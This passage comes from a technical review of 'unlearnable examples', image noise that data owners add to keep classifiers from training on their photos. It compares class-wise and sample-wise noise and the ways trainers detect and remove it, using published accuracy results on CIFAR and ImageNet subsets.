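The person with weekly uploads probably also has older photographs online without noise, and friends may post more. In the face study, every training photograph of a protected person had noise. If only some do, the model can still learn to recognise the person from the rest. A class-wise pattern makes it easy to add noise to every future photograph, but it doesn't add noise to the ones already online.

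The unprotected photographs might become less useful if the noisy ones actively harmed training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports such an effect. A network trained on a clean half of the data scored 91.16%, and adding noisy images lowered this to 69.68%. In Huang and colleagues' mixtures, the noisy images slightly improved the result. Telling whether the newer method is really different would require testing both kinds of noise under the same training settings.

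### Training without labels

A trainer can do most of the training without labels by using contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, for example with different crops and colours. SimCLR, one common method, also pushes the features of different pictures apart. MoCo and BYOL use a second, slowly updated copy of the network, called a momentum encoder. After this training, the trainer freezes the network and fits a linear classifier on its features, which is the only step that needs labels.

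Noise made for supervised training does very little against contrastive learning. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimizing noise, Ren and colleagues measured 14.74% accuracy with supervised training but 89.79% with SimCLR, compared with 90.04% for SimCLR on clean pictures. Synthetic noise left SimCLR at 88.93%. He, Zha and Katabi (2022) found in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* that the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues was slightly more effective, lowering accuracy from 91.8% to 81.5%. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two copies of the same picture, and a pattern that marks a picture as a bird gives little help with that.

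He and colleagues therefore computed noise that lowers the contrastive loss itself, in both forms. In the class-wise version, they add up the gradients of all the images in a class before each update. The accuracy of the final classifier on clean pictures, in per cent, was:

| Dataset | Trainer's method | Clean | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
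| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 91.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6 | 19.9 | 34.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 65.2 | 21.8 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | SimCLR | 69.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 |

Sample-wise noise was stronger in five of the seven comparisons, the reverse of the usual result for error-minimizing noise with labels. But in these comparisons the owner knows which method the trainer will use. When He and colleagues made sample-wise noise with SimCLR, accuracy was 44.9% if the trainer also used SimCLR, but 82.0% with MoCo and 85.4% with BYOL. Class-wise noise made with SimCLR gave between 67.2% and 68.4% whichever method the trainer chose, and class-wise noise made with BYOL between 56.9% and 61.8%. An owner who can't predict the method is probably better off with class-wise noise, though a classifier with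 60% accuracy has still learned a good deal.

The class-wise form also protects against a trainer who uses labels. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached only 10.0% to 10.2% accuracy, because the noise still works as a shortcut for the class. When Ren and colleagues tested contrastive noise made without labels, ordinary training reached 92.86%, almost as high as on clean data. Their own noise, which combines the contrastive loss with the class-separation term, reduced accuracy to 10.67% with labels and 52.38% with SimCLR. He and colleagues acknowledge that their class-wise noise requires labels, so it doesn't help an owner who has none.

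Class-wise and sample-wise contrastive noise also had different effects when part of the data was clean. SimCLR scored 70.6% when trained on only the clean 10% of CIFAR-10. Adding the other 90% with class-wise noise raised this to 76.5%, while adding it with sample-wise noise lowered it to 59.1%. When half the data was clean, adding the sample-wise images still lowered the score from 85.2% to 83.7%, but when 80% was clean, it made no difference.

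## How can a trainer detect and remove a pattern shared by a whole class?

When an owner adds the same pattern to every photograph in a class, the trainer receives thousands of copies of it. The trainer can calculate the pattern from one leaked original, or look for what the images in the class have in common. Some of these methods also work on sample-wise noise, though usually less well.

### Leaked originals

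Subtracting one leaked original from its poisoned copy gives the class-wise pattern, δ_y = x' − x, so the trainer needs only one original per class. That is ten pictures for CIFAR-10, or 0.02% of the training set, and 100 for CIFAR-100.

The subtraction is not always exact. If a colour value was 252 and the pattern added 8, the image file stores the maximum of 255, so the difference is 3 instead of 8. File compression also adds small errors. A second or third original from the same class would correct most of these values, because a pixel that is nearly white in one bird photograph is usually darker in another.

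The trainer may not need the original of a protected picture to recover the pattern. The main convenience of class-wise noise is that the owner can add one stored pattern to any new picture of that class. If the owner uses a tool that does this for birds, anyone else with access to it could submit their own picture labeled "bird" and subtract that picture from the result.

*BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trainer with access to such a tool can also defeat sample-wise noise, but needs more than one picture. The trainer has a large set of protected images and a few hundred similar unprotected ones, such as photographs from before the owner started using the tool, or pictures that other people took at a party. The trainer runs the unprotected images through the tool to get pairs of images with and without noise. A diffusion bridge model, a network that turns one kind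 of image into another in many small steps, learns from these pairs to recover the original from the protected version. The trainer then applies the model to the large set of protected images, none of which were in the pairs.

The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in per cent after training on 40,000 protected CIFAR-10 images. The same network reached 94.01% when trained on the original images.

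| Noise | Form | No removal | Removal learned from 500 pairs | Removal learned from 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 13.05 | 93.98 | 93.95 |
| One-pixel Shortcut | class-wise | 12.01 | 92.99 | 93.92 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 23.79 | 93.64 | 93.87 |
| Autoregressive | sample-wise | 13.52 | 93.86 | 93.56 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 20.96 | 84.34 | 93.50 |
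| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | sample-wise | 7.68 | 80.20 | 93.07 |

If a trainer obtains the clean original of one image with a sample-wise perturbation, subtraction reveals the noise for that image only, but 500 pairs of clean and poisoned images are enough to remove the noise from nearly all of the images. The error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues was the hardest to remove. Even with 4,000 pairs, accuracy on CIFAR-100 reached only 69.92%, compared with 74.27% with clean images.

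These conditions favour the trainer. Wang and colleagues report the best of four settings for each result, but a trainer without clean test images could not identify the best setting as easily. They also computed the sample-wise error-minimizing noise for the leaked and protected images together, because separate runs might produce different noise. They acknowledge that this may be a slightly stronger leak than their scenario allows.

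Using pairs of clean and protected images to learn how to remove the noise helps much more than adding the clean images to the training set. When Wang and colleagues added 500 unprotected images to a training set protected by sample-wise error-minimizing noise, accuracy reached 43.6%, about 50 points lower than when they used the same number to learn to remove the noise.

The leaked pictures have to resemble the protected ones, at least for most kinds of noise. Wang and colleagues trained the bridge model on 4,000 pairs from CIFAR-100 and applied it to CIFAR-10. Accuracy recovered to 93.43% with One-pixel Shortcut and 90.26% with synthetic noise, but to only 63.90% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 32.16% with autoregressive noise. They suggest that the first two transfer well because their patterns are more regular. A trainer facing class-wise noise would have little reason to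 use the model, because training it took about 22.5 hours on one A100 GPU, while subtracting one pattern for each of the ten classes takes no noticeable time.

### Averaging the images of a class

Even without a leaked picture, the trainer can average all the images that share a label. The average of the poisoned bird images is the average of the clean bird images plus the bird pattern. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

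Each colour value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the random error in an average over 5,000 images is 0.25 / √5,000, or about 0.0035. The noise moves each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, which is about nine times the random error. The pattern is therefore clearly present in the average, but the trainer doesn't know what the clean average looks like.

The clean average is smooth, however, because birds appear in different places, sizes and poses. Averaging 5,000 of them gives a soft patch in which neighbouring pixels have almost the same colour. A random pattern shared by the class does not blur, because every image carries it in the same position. If each value of the pattern is either +8/255 or −8/255, two neighbours differ by 0.063 about half the time. The trainer can take each value of the average and subtract the mean of its eight neighbours in the same colour. This nearly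 cancels the soft patch and leaves a result that is positive where the pattern is +8/255 and negative where it is −8/255. The method fails where all eight neighbours have the same sign as the value itself, which happens about once in 256 values.

Coarser patterns are harder to separate from the clean average. With four tinted quarters, the average shows the borders between them, but a class tinted all over looks the same as one whose photographs are naturally a little greener. The average is also less accurate for smaller classes. Its error is about 0.011 for a class of 500 images and 0.035, slightly more than the noise, for 50 photographs of one person.

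Averaging is much less effective against sample-wise noise. Error-minimizing patterns within a class share a component that makes up about 35% of each pattern's length. This component would add up to about 0.011 per value to the average, which is enough to detect, but subtracting it would leave about 94% of each pattern's length. For autoregressive noise, the shared component is smaller than the random error.

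In a 2023 study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried the simplest version of averaging, subtracting the whole class average from every training image in the class. The class averages showed the blocks of synthetic noise and the altered pixel of One-pixel Shortcut, but these were blurred together with features of the pictures. After the subtraction, ResNet-18 scored only 13.05% with synthetic noise and 12.62% with One-pixel Shortcut. One reason the researchers give is that the trainer can't subtract class averages from test images, whose classes are unknown.

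The subtraction also creates a new class-wise perturbation. Subtracting the average of the poisoned birds removes the pattern added to them, but it also removes the average clean bird, and only from images labelled "bird". The network can use the absence of that smooth average as a shortcut, just as it used the noise. To avoid this, a trainer would have to remove only the rough part of the average and leave the smooth part. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test this.

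### Signs that a dataset carries noise

The trainer first has to suspect that the images contain such a pattern. Trainers usually check the network on images held back from the collected data, and these carry the same noise as the rest. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 correctly labelled between 99.98% and 100% of these held-back images for five kinds of noise. Zhu and colleagues point out that a trainer who sees this score may conclude that nothing is wrong. An experienced trainer could instead become suspicious, since ResNet-18 normally reaches about 94% on this dataset.

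Zhu and colleagues propose two tests that check a whole dataset for poisoning. The first, Simple Networks Detection, trains a linear model or a two-layer network on the images and labels. If the model classifies more than 70% of its training images correctly, the test flags the dataset as poisoned. Clean photographs are too varied for such a simple model to fit, but most availability noise is easy to fit, as the linear separability results show.

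The second, the Bias-shifting Noise Test, works as follows:

1. Set aside part of the dataset for checking.
2. Add the same large number to every colour value in the rest, either +0.5 or −0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which makes the pictures far brighter or darker.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the images set aside, which still have their normal brightness, and flag the dataset if this exceeds 70%.

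A network that has learned to recognise birds in very dark pictures does badly on normal ones. The change in brightness affects the noise much less, presumably because a network can detect the noise from differences between neighbouring values, which a constant shift does not change.

The table shows the trained models' accuracy on CIFAR-100, not the share of poisoned datasets that each test catches. An accuracy above 70% counts as a detection.

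| Noise | Form | Linear model | Two-layer network | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.71 | 26.52 | 42.15 | 29.02 |
| Random | class-wise | 99.86 | 84.19 | 99.98 | 97.62 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 99.96 | 84.78 | 100 | 100 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 99.37 | 83.94 | 100 | 100 |
| Error-maximizing | sample-wise | 37.41 | 83.34 | 97.56 | 76.02 |
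| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 40.25 | 89.94 | 97.84 | 76.00 |

Error-minimizing noise is as easy to detect in the sample-wise form as in the class-wise form, so using a separate pattern for each image doesn't hide that a dataset carries noise. It hides the noise only from the linear model, and only with some methods.

Zhu and colleagues tested 30 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The linear model missed six, none of which had random, patch, one-pixel or error-minimizing noise. The two-layer network and the shift of −0.5 each missed one, but not the same one, so a trainer who ran both would have caught all 30.

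There is much less evidence on false alarms. None of the tests flagged a clean dataset at the 70% bound, but only three clean datasets were tested, and the two-layer network reached 57.33% on one of them. The first test would wrongly flag MNIST, a clean dataset of handwritten digits, because the digits are simple enough for a linear model to label about 90% of them correctly. The trainer would have to set the bound based on the accuracy a simple model normally reaches on similar pictures, which the trainer may not know.

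The trainer also has to run the first test without heavy data augmentation. When Zhu and colleagues applied the crops, colour changes and grey-scale conversion common in contrastive learning, the two-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise error-minimizing noise fell to 27.28%, close to its 27.41% on clean CIFAR-10.

### Detection when only part of the data is poisoned

Both tests judge a dataset as a whole, which suits a company that scraped everything from one protected source. With a mixture, the signal fades. Zhu and colleagues ran the shift of −0.5 on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images and obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

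| Share poisoned | Random, class-wise | Error-minimizing, class-wise | Error-minimizing, sample-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 97.85 |
| 80% | 86.24 | 85.38 | 85.06 |
| 60% | 77.53 | 75.18 | 73.66 |
| 40% | 65.92 | 62.07 | 71.59 |
| 20% | 53.07 | 53.44 | 70.73 |
| 0% | 49.08 | 49.08 | 49.08 |

At 60%, the test still flagged all three datasets. At 40% and 20%, it flagged only the one with sample-wise noise, and only narrowly. This is one of the few results in which class-wise noise is harder to detect than sample-wise noise, and Zhu and colleagues do not explain it. The sample-wise figures hardly change between 60% and 20%, which is odd enough that the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

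In practice, only a small share of the images may be protected. *When Priors Backfire* includes experiments in which only 10% to 30% are, and a few users among millions would make up far less. If the noise covers whole classes, as in face recognition, the trainer could check the linear model's accuracy on each class separately. A model that classifies nearly every photograph of one person correctly and does badly on everyone else has probably learned a class-wise pattern. Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy over all classes.

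In *CUDA* (2023), the owner blurs every image of a class with the same filter instead of adding a pattern. The linear model flagged this dataset with 97.89%, but the brightness test gave only 13.62% and 25.08%. According to *CUDA*, it may not always be possible to tell whether a blurred image is poisoned. However, filtered images tend to have dark or black pixels along their edges, and the detector in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses this to identify them. It adds up the red, green and blue values separately along each of the four edges, and a support vector machine classifies the image from the resulting 12 numbers. Unlike the tests by Zhu and colleagues, this one judges single images. An owner could probably avoid it by filling in the edges before publishing.

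### Making the noise hard for a simple network to learn

Zhu and colleagues also built a defence from their first test. If availability noise works because even a simple network can learn it, changing the images until a simple network can't learn them should let a larger network learn the image content. The trainer adversarially trains a two-layer network on the poisoned dataset, adds to each image a small change that raises that network's loss, and then trains a ResNet-18 on the changed images with the strong augmentations used in contrastive learning.

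On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as follows, in per cent:

| Noise | Form | No defence | Added noise only | Strong augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 patches | class-wise | 19.86 | 56.35 | 77.20 | 93.51 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 10.09 | 10.72 | 75.62 | 88.01 |
| NTGA | sample-wise | 11.23 | 17.96 | 78.48 | 89.00 |
| Autoregressive | sample-wise | 17.18 | 14.57 | 75.81 | 80.20 |
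| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 25.30 | 25.69 | 79.21 | 79.28 |
| Error-maximizing | sample-wise | 7.19 | 28.74 | 56.96 | 61.19 |

Accuracy recovered most fully on the class-wise poison, to within about a point of clean training, but the comparison includes only one class-wise poison. Most of the gain came from the augmentation. The added noise alone did almost nothing against most sample-wise poisons but helped considerably when combined with augmentation. The whole procedure took about 80 minutes, compared with about 270 for adversarial training of the full network.

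Error-maximizing noise was the most resistant. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because the poison already raises a network's loss, so adding more noise of the same kind does little to hide it. When they instead added changes that lowered the two-layer network's loss, accuracy rose from 61.19% to 74.36%. A trainer would have to know which kind of noise the data carries to choose the right version.

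### Orthogonal Projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a removal method specifically for class-wise noise. A linear model trained on class-wise poisoned images has to find the patterns to fit its labels, so its weights show where the patterns are. Orthogonal Projection uses those weights in four steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the poisoned images and their labels. For CIFAR-10, its weights W form a table of 3,072 rows and ten columns, one column per class.
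2. Split the table into a product, W = QR. The ten columns of Q cover the same directions as those of W, but each has length 1 and they all stand at right angles to one another. R is a ten-by-ten table that rebuilds W from them.
3. Replace the images X by X_r = X − QQᵀX.
4. Train the network on X_r with the original labels.

In the third step, multiplying an image by Qᵀ gives ten numbers, which measure how much of each direction the image contains. Multiplying those numbers by Q gives an image made up only of the ten directions, which the trainer then subtracts from the original. For example, if an image has just two values, (5, 10), and the only direction is (0.6, 0.8), the image contains 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11 of that direction. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which contains none of it, since −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.

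After the projection, Wᵀ times any image is zero, so the linear classifier that had fitted the training set can no longer separate the classes. Any class pattern that lies entirely within the ten directions disappears from every image. Unlike subtracting a class average, the projection doesn't depend on the label, so it doesn't add a new pattern that identifies the class.

The linear model's weights resemble the noise. For One-pixel Shortcut, the altered pixel of each class stands out in the weights, and for synthetic noise, the blocks are much clearer in the weights than in the class averages. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained the linear model for only 20 epochs because longer training often made the results worse, possibly because of overfitting. Besides ordinary training, the method requires only fitting this small model and making one pass over the dataset.

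The table shows percent clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without the projection. ViT is the vision transformer from the earlier comparison.

| Noise | Form | ResNet-18, no removal | ResNet-18, projection | ViT, no removal | ViT, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.37 | 90.16 | 84.99 | 74.14 |
| Random | class-wise | 10.03 | 90.37 | 29.66 | 73.05 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 14.49 | 89.98 | 12.19 | 76.01 |
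| One-pixel Shortcut | class-wise | 15.35 | 87.94 | 21.58 | 72.80 |
| Four patches | class-wise | 10.32 | 86.87 | 15.00 | 67.20 |
| Synthetic | sample-wise | 25.75 | 87.99 | 29.40 | 74.77 |
| NTGA | sample-wise | 40.78 | 82.21 | 32.67 | 66.19 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 24.56 | 65.17 | 25.39 | 60.15 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 26.86 | 25.83 | 28.24 | 37.34 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | sample-wise | 7.96 | 14.74 | 31.33 | 41.49 |
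| Autoregressive | sample-wise | 13.77 | 13.03 | 17.13 | 35.11 |

The projection method worked against all four class-wise poisons. With ResNet-18, accuracy came within about three points of the 90.16% reached with projected clean images, and it was practically equal for random and error-minimizing noise. This is the clearest difference between class-wise and sample-wise noise in any of the removal tests here. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) also describes the method as stronger against class-wise noise and weaker against autoregressive noise, and proposes nonlinear changes to the images for cases that a linear method can't handle.

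### Why some sample-wise noise fell and some did not

Synthetic noise and NTGA are sample-wise, but the projection removed most of their effect. Their patterns share a strong component within each class, so a linear model can treat them much like class-wise patterns.

The NTGA result is hard to reconcile with another measurement by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in which a linear model fitted only 31.48% of the NTGA images, compared with 53.94% of clean images. Zhu and colleagues had measured 97.39% on what should be the same kind of data. Differences in the released copies or in training may explain the discrepancy.

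With error-maximizing, robust error-minimizing and autoregressive noise, the linear model learned weights that looked like those learned from clean pictures. The projection then removed parts of the birds and ships and left the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of these perturbations, which makes it hard for a linear model to find a few directions to remove.

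Sample-wise error-minimizing noise is more puzzling because the linear model fits those images perfectly, yet the projected images give only 65.17%. A small illustrative calculation suggests why. Suppose half the birds carry pattern a and half carry pattern b, with a and b equally long and at right angles. A linear model would give "bird" a weight in the direction a + b, which detects both. Removing that direction from a leaves (a − b)/2, and removing it from b leaves (b − a)/2. Each remainder keeps 71% of the original length. No linear model can use them, because they point in opposite directions, but a deep network can learn to classify either one as "bird". With 5,000 patterns per class, the ten removed directions account for even less of each pattern.

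If this is right, Orthogonal Projection could fail even against class-wise noise when the owner gives each class a few patterns instead of one. In 2021, Huang and colleagues found two patterns per class slightly weaker than one, but none of the 11 poisons in the 2023 study gave each class a few patterns. One of the 11 may be a class-wise poison that projection handles poorly. It combines One-pixel Shortcut with error-minimizing noise, and projection raised accuracy from 20.11% to only 39.43%. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the error-minimizing part as class-wise but list the combination among the sample-wise poisons, so its classification is unclear.

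### What the projection costs

The projection removes only ten of 3,072 directions, but they are the ones that best predict the label in the linear model. In clean data, these directions are features of the images themselves, so removing them lowers accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10, the projection lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.37% to 90.16% and the ViT's by almost 11 points.

On CIFAR-100, with 100 directions to remove, the damage was far greater:

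| Noise on CIFAR-100 | Form | No removal | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.14 | 26.78 |
| Random | class-wise | 1.30 | 51.23 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 1.72 | 41.83 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 8.11 | 28.44 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | sample-wise | 5.93 | 25.24 |

After projection, a network trained on images with class-wise noise did much better than one trained on clean images. When the images contain a class-wise pattern, the linear model's 100 directions capture the noise, so projecting them out leaves most of the picture intact, whereas on clean images they capture the picture itself. A trainer should therefore test a dataset for noise before projecting it. Even if the test finds noise, projection is poorly suited to a dataset with many classes and small images, since the best CIFAR-100 result is still 23 points below clean training.

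Sandoval-Segura and colleagues expect projection to do less damage on larger images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so removing 100 directions affects less than 0.1% of its dimensions, compared with 3.3% for CIFAR-100. They report no projection results for 224 by 224 images.

### What owners can do about it

The most direct response to leaked originals is to control who can use the protection tool. Wang and colleagues recommend that a service check whether users own the pictures they submit and stop two users from registering the same artistic style. They also recommend that published methods include secret settings, such as random seeds, so that outsiders can't reproduce the noise exactly. They advise against programs that people run on their own computers, because the provider can't see who uses them. None of these measures help if the owner has ever posted a class-wise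 protected photograph without its noise.

An owner could limit that damage by changing the pattern regularly. If the bird pattern changed each month, a trainer with one leaked original could remove the pattern only from that month's birds. However, using more patterns would weaken the shortcut, if the result with two patterns per class holds for larger numbers.

Mixing different kinds of noise does not seem to prevent removal. Wang and colleagues added noise to each CIFAR-10 image using one of five methods, chosen at random. ResNet-18 reached 61.60% accuracy without any removal, because each shortcut covered only part of the data. It reached 93.14% after a bridge model trained on 500 pairs had removed the noise. Wang and colleagues know of no availability noise that resists removal by diffusion models.

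*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) presents another method for trainers. Perturbation-Induced Linearization, the fast sample-wise method of Liu and colleagues, may be a step backwards for data owners because its perturbations could be easier to remove. Its patterns probably resemble one another closely within each class. The same similarity made synthetic noise and NTGA easy to project away, so Orthogonal Projection is a sensible first defence for a trainer to try.

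## Which kind better survives augmentation, adversarial training and purification?

A trainer can weaken the noise without looking for a shared pattern by applying data augmentation, adversarial training or compression to every image. Class-wise noise withstands augmentation better than sample-wise noise. Adversarial training defeats ordinary noise of both kinds about equally. Against compression and purification, how the noise was generated seems to matter more than whether it is class-wise or sample-wise.

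### Augmentation

The basic tests by Huang and colleagues already included random shifts, crops, flips and rotations. In 2021 they also tried four stronger kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10:

- Cutout blanks out a square of each image, here 16 by 16 pixels, or a quarter of the picture.
- Mixup blends two random training images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to the area each image covers.
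- Fast AutoAugment searches for combinations of simple changes that improve training. Huang and colleagues used a ready-made combination that changes contrast, brightness and sharpness, rotates the image and applies Cutout.

The table shows ResNet-18's clean test accuracy (%) after training on images that all carry error-minimizing noise. The same network reached 94.95% when trained on clean data.

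| Added augmentation | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| Cutout | 19.30 | 14.62 |
| CutMix | 22.40 | 16.19 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70 | 22.89 |
| Mixup | 58.51 | 17.63 |

Mixup raised accuracy by almost 39 points, to 58.51%, with sample-wise noise and by about one point with class-wise noise. The sample-wise result is still 36 points below clean training, so a trainer who relied on Mixup alone would have a poor model.

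### Why blending two images hurts sample-wise noise more

Huang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but the way noise blends may explain it. Suppose Mixup combines 70% of a bird photograph with 30% of a ship photograph, and the label becomes 70% "bird" and 30% "ship". With class-wise noise, the blended image contains the bird pattern at 70% strength and the ship pattern at 30%. The network can still work out the label from the strengths of the two patterns, without looking at the bird or the ship, and the same rule holds for every image in both classes.

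With sample-wise noise, only the part shared by a class's patterns behaves this way. In error-minimizing noise, that part makes up only about a third of each pattern's length. The blended image contains a weak trace of "bird", a weaker trace of "ship" and two individual remainders from which the network can learn little about the proportions. Each remainder was also fitted to a single photograph, and Mixup lays a second one over it. Ren and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise weakened when they moved it to other images of the same class. The shared traces probably still separate the classes, but the network needs longer to learn the proportions from them, and it learns about the pictures in the meantime.

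CutMix fits this explanation. The rectangle it pastes keeps its noise at full strength, over the same part of the photograph the noise was made for. CutMix raised accuracy with sample-wise noise by only 2.5 points.

Repetition seems to be what protects class-wise noise. Huang and colleagues ran Fast AutoAugment on several variants of it:

| Class-wise variant | Without Fast AutoAugment | With Fast AutoAugment |
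|---|---|---|
| One pattern per class, whole image | 16.42 | 22.89 |
| One pattern per class plus random noise | 14.94 | 30.40 |
| Two patterns per class, chosen at random | 25.41 | 56.20 |
| 24-by-24 patch at a random position | 26.42 | 50.60 |
| 16-by-16 patch at a random position | 19.19 | 36.69 |
| 8-by-8 patch at a random position | 87.23 | 90.66 |

Two patterns per class did worse under Fast AutoAugment than 50,000 separate ones (56.20% against 42.70%). An owner who changes the class pattern every month to limit the damage from a leaked original may therefore lose some resistance to augmentation. Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 16-by-16 patch held up better than a 24-by-24 one, and suspect that augmentation more often leaves a smaller patch unchanged.

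Newer results suggest a weaker contrast between the two forms. In 2026, Cai and colleagues reported 32.83% test accuracy under Mixup for error-minimizing noise, which they call class-wise. This is nearly twice the class-wise figure from 2021. Test accuracy was only 14.59% for autoregressive noise, which is sample-wise. Sample-wise noise can therefore survive Mixup if the patterns within a class share the right kind of structure.

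### Why adversarial training defeats both forms

At every step of adversarial training, the trainer searches for a small change to each image that raises the network's loss, then trains on the changed image. The radius is the largest change allowed to any colour value. When the radius is 8/255, the usual budget for the poisoning noise, there is a short argument that neither class-wise nor sample-wise noise remains a useful shortcut.

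Suppose a bird image has noise a and a ship image has noise b, both within 8/255, and let m be the pattern halfway between a and b. Because a and b differ by at most 16/255 at any value, neither is more than 8/255 away from m. The search in adversarial training can therefore turn either noise into m. A network that relied only on the noise would then receive the same input under two labels, and its loss would stay high until it used the pictures. The argument depends only on the budget, so it holds whether a is added to one bird or to all 5,000.

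Huang and colleagues make the same point in terms of features. Small changes can erase some of the features a network uses, and adversarial training forces it to rely on the rest. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached about 85% accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10. Later tests, from 2023, gave 85.64% and 85.56% for the two forms, a negligible difference.

These scores are about ten points below ordinary training on clean images, and almost all of that loss comes from adversarial training rather than the noise. Cai and colleagues report 84.99% accuracy for adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 and 84.80% with error-minimizing noise. Adversarial training also takes much more computation, since each training step includes a search for adversarial perturbations.

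The trainer may not need the full radius. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, adversarially trained networks at radii from 0 to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 images with noise of up to 8/255. Clean test accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Noise | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 90.90 | 89.51 |
| Error-minimizing | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 87.71 | 88.62 |
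| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 22.51 | 92.16 | 90.53 | 89.55 | 88.02 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 14.28 | 25.41 | 30.85 | 48.16 |
| Stable error-minimizing | 13.00 | 12.16 | 11.49 | 20.91 | 31.92 |

A radius of 1/255 was enough to undo the error-maximizing noise, and 3/255 undid nearly all of the error-minimizing noise. At these radii the search can't bring the two patterns together, so the midpoint argument doesn't apply. Such small radii probably work because networks don't detect the noise in the most robust way available, as the random changes that Zhu and colleagues added to class-wise patterns had already suggested.

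An owner gains little by making the noise stronger. Huang and colleagues raised it to 24/255, which is easily visible and three times the trainer's radius of 8/255, but accuracy after adversarial training fell only to 79%.

### Noise built to resist adversarial training

Robust Unlearnable Examples, a 2022 method by Fu and colleagues, makes the noise on a surrogate that is itself adversarially trained. It also applies random image transformations while computing the noise, so that crops and similar changes don't spoil it. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues, the final noise is

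δᵘ = argmin over ‖δᵘ‖ ≤ ρ_u of the average over t of [ max over ‖δᵃ‖ ≤ ρ_a of L(f(t(x + δᵘ) + δᵃ), y) ].

Here δᵘ is the owner's noise and ρ_u its budget, t is a random transformation, and δᵃ is the change an adversarial trainer might make, up to a radius of ρ_a. The owner picks the noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such change. The surrogate is also trained to lower the loss, so the problem is "min-min-max" rather than the original min-min.

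The extra level is expensive. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured 22 hours for CIFAR-10, so they tested which part of the procedure was worth the time. They switched the adversarial changes on or off in the two places where the method uses them, and recorded the accuracy of an adversarially trained network:

| Adversarial changes while training the surrogate | Changes while updating the noise | Time to make the noise | Test accuracy |
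|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Adversarial | 22 hours | 46.72 |
| No | Adversarial | 15 hours | 88.28 |
| Yes | None | 6 hours | 37.90 |
| Yes | Random | 6 hours | 30.26 |

All of the protection came from the surrogate. Updating the noise itself against adversarial changes made the noise worse, possibly because it became fitted to one kind of change with little variety. The last row is Stable Error-Minimizing Noise, which Liu, Xu and colleagues propose. It updates the noise against random changes of the same size, which are more varied and don't have to be searched for.

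The advantage is smaller on larger images. At a radius of 4/255 on the 100-class ImageNet subset, accuracy was 37.82% with the stable noise, 41.66% with the robust noise and 66.62% on clean data. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 20.25%, 27.10% and 64.50%.

Both methods assume that the owner's budget exceeds the trainer's radius, and the midpoint argument explains why they must. But the trainer chooses the radius after the owner has released the images, and can pick 8/255 if about 85% accuracy is good enough. So at least while the noise has to stay within 8/255, protection against adversarial training only makes the trainer accept a less accurate model.

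Liu, Xu and colleagues make a separate pattern for each image with both kinds of noise, and do not compare a class-wise version of either. There is some reason to try one. Sample-wise error-minimizing patterns share a component of roughly 3/255 per colour value, which is less than a radius of 4/255. A class-wise pattern that uses the whole budget at every value would keep half of its difference from another class's pattern at that radius. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a network would learn to use the remaining half. A class-wise version might also be much faster to make, as it was for ordinary error-minimizing noise.

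### Compression and filtering

Adversarial training changes how the network learns. Compression changes only the images, and costs the trainer almost nothing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, describe the best-known version, Image Shortcut Squeezing, a 2023 method that uses three standard operations:

- JPEG compression rounds off fine detail within small blocks of the image.
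- Greyscale conversion merges the red, green and blue values into one brightness value, which removes noise that consists of a tint.
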